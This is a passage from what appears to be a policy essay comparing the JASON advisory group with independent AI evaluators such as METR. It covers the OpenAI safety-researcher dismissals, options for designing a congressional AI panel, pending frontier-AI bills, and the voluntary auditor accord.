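| Who picks the questions? | METR and Anthropic together, though Anthropic dropped one check | Each organization and OpenAI together, though Apollo disputes OpenAI's reading of its scope |
| Who controls the findings? | METR publishes them; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | The organizations publish them; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
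| Who can stop the work? | METR's donors, or Anthropic by ending access | OpenAI, by ending access or not renewing the pilots |

Money matters less here than it did for JASON. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly eight times what the government spends on JASON in a year. Anthropic could not bankrupt METR by canceling a contract. But however much money METR raised, without access it would have only public models and whatever the company chose to publish.

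### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times for its November assessment, and documents would not have replaced those interviews.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about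 safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a real rule about confidential information and still enforce it most strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated similar cases. Whatever the company intended, employees who read about the firings may hesitate to answer an evaluator frankly. The Jasons had less to fear from a client because they were not its employees, but they too relied on laboratory staff to brief them. An AI panel would need written rules on what employees may tell it, and a promise from companies not to punish employees who follow them. OpenAI's protocols for its November pilots include a section on discussions with employees.

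### Designing a panel

Congress could write a law creating a panel that avoids some of JASON's troubles. Several protections are available, and each has a price.

A statutory mandate with a long notice period would have given JASON's other sponsors time to act in 2019. Congress has since given JASON such a mandate, but a new version should also cover a contract that simply expires. The risk is that Congress will keep a panel going after it has stopped being useful. An AI panel would also need a legal right to see companies' models and records. Without that right, it would be protected from closure but have little to study. Companies would reasonably object to the burden and the risk of leaks, since each additional person with access to an unreleased model adds another way for it to be stolen.

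Having several funders did not protect JASON in 2019, because all of them used one contract. A second contract would have helped, but the government would have had to pay some overhead twice. Two agencies could instead share one contract that neither could end alone. This would cost less than two contracts but give the agencies more to disagree about.

Multi-year funding would have protected JASON in 2020, when the Pentagon requested no funds for the group. It would also let an AI panel buy its own computing power instead of accepting free use from the companies it reviews. Legislators would give up their yearly chance to cut a panel that performs badly, but limiting the funding to three years, with an outside review in the second year, would reduce that risk.

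JASON's members choose its new members, which protected the group from DARPA in 2002 but also narrowed its membership. An AI panel could choose members the same way but reserve some seats for people who have recently trained frontier models, if they sell their stock and stay out of studies of their former employers. It should also publish its roster and its members' financial interests, which JASON does not do. Some good candidates would decline these terms, especially people with valuable shares.

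A fixed deadline for an unclassified summary would have prevented the NNSA from holding back JASON's plutonium findings until after the public comment period. For AI the deadline would have to be short. At the current rate, the length of task that models can handle would grow by about half before a 60-day deadline, and would more than double during a delay as long as the NNSA's. A sponsor that must publish may ask fewer awkward questions, or the panel may write a summary too vague to be useful. The panel should therefore have the same right as METR to disclose what kind of evidence the sponsor or company removed, and how much the conclusions rely on it.

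A second reporting line, to Congress, might have mattered most in August 1967, when senators rejected McNamara's case on the bombing without having seen the study that supported it. Congress might also have ended the hafnium program before 2004 if JASON had sent it the 1999 review directly. In both cases, senators could still have ignored the evidence, but they could not have claimed to lack it. But the reporting line would also make presidents and agency heads warier of commissioning studies that the opposing party might use against them. The panel could reduce this problem by reporting only to the leaders of a few committees, after a delay of perhaps 30 days to let the sponsor respond.

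On AI, Congress now has to rely on what the companies allow evaluators to publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's November findings. A subpoena would probably get the evidence once, but it might make every company less willing to let evaluators in. A standing arrangement that covers all the large developers would be fairer and would give none of them a reason to regret cooperating.

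If Congress could adopt only two of these protections, the best would be a legal right of access and a short deadline for the public summary. Without a right of access, even independent members may lack the evidence they need, and little stops an official from ignoring advice that stays secret.

### The bills and the outside auditors

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three has become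 law.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of access, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies and a company could not remove them for asking questions it disliked. But the evaluators would answer to a regulator in the same department that houses CAISI, where political officials have already intervened in staffing and publication. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start. At the current rate, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

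A panel modeled on JASON could complement a government AI regulator. The regulator's evaluators would test models all year, and the panel would review their methods and a sample of their conclusions. The panel would need its own funding and a way to report directly to Congress, because if it relied on the regulator for both, it would find it hard to say that the regulator was failing.

The White House has chosen a faster and weaker arrangement. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31.

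Auditors can start work within weeks, sooner than any bill could take effect. But each company will choose its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has the same reason to be tactful as an adviser who wants reappointment. Financial auditors face this problem too, but they can point to detailed accounting rules when a client objects. Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, warned in September that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature given the state of the science, because the companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could verify. The accord's auditors will at first have even less to check against, because the companies must hire them before the minimum standards are due.
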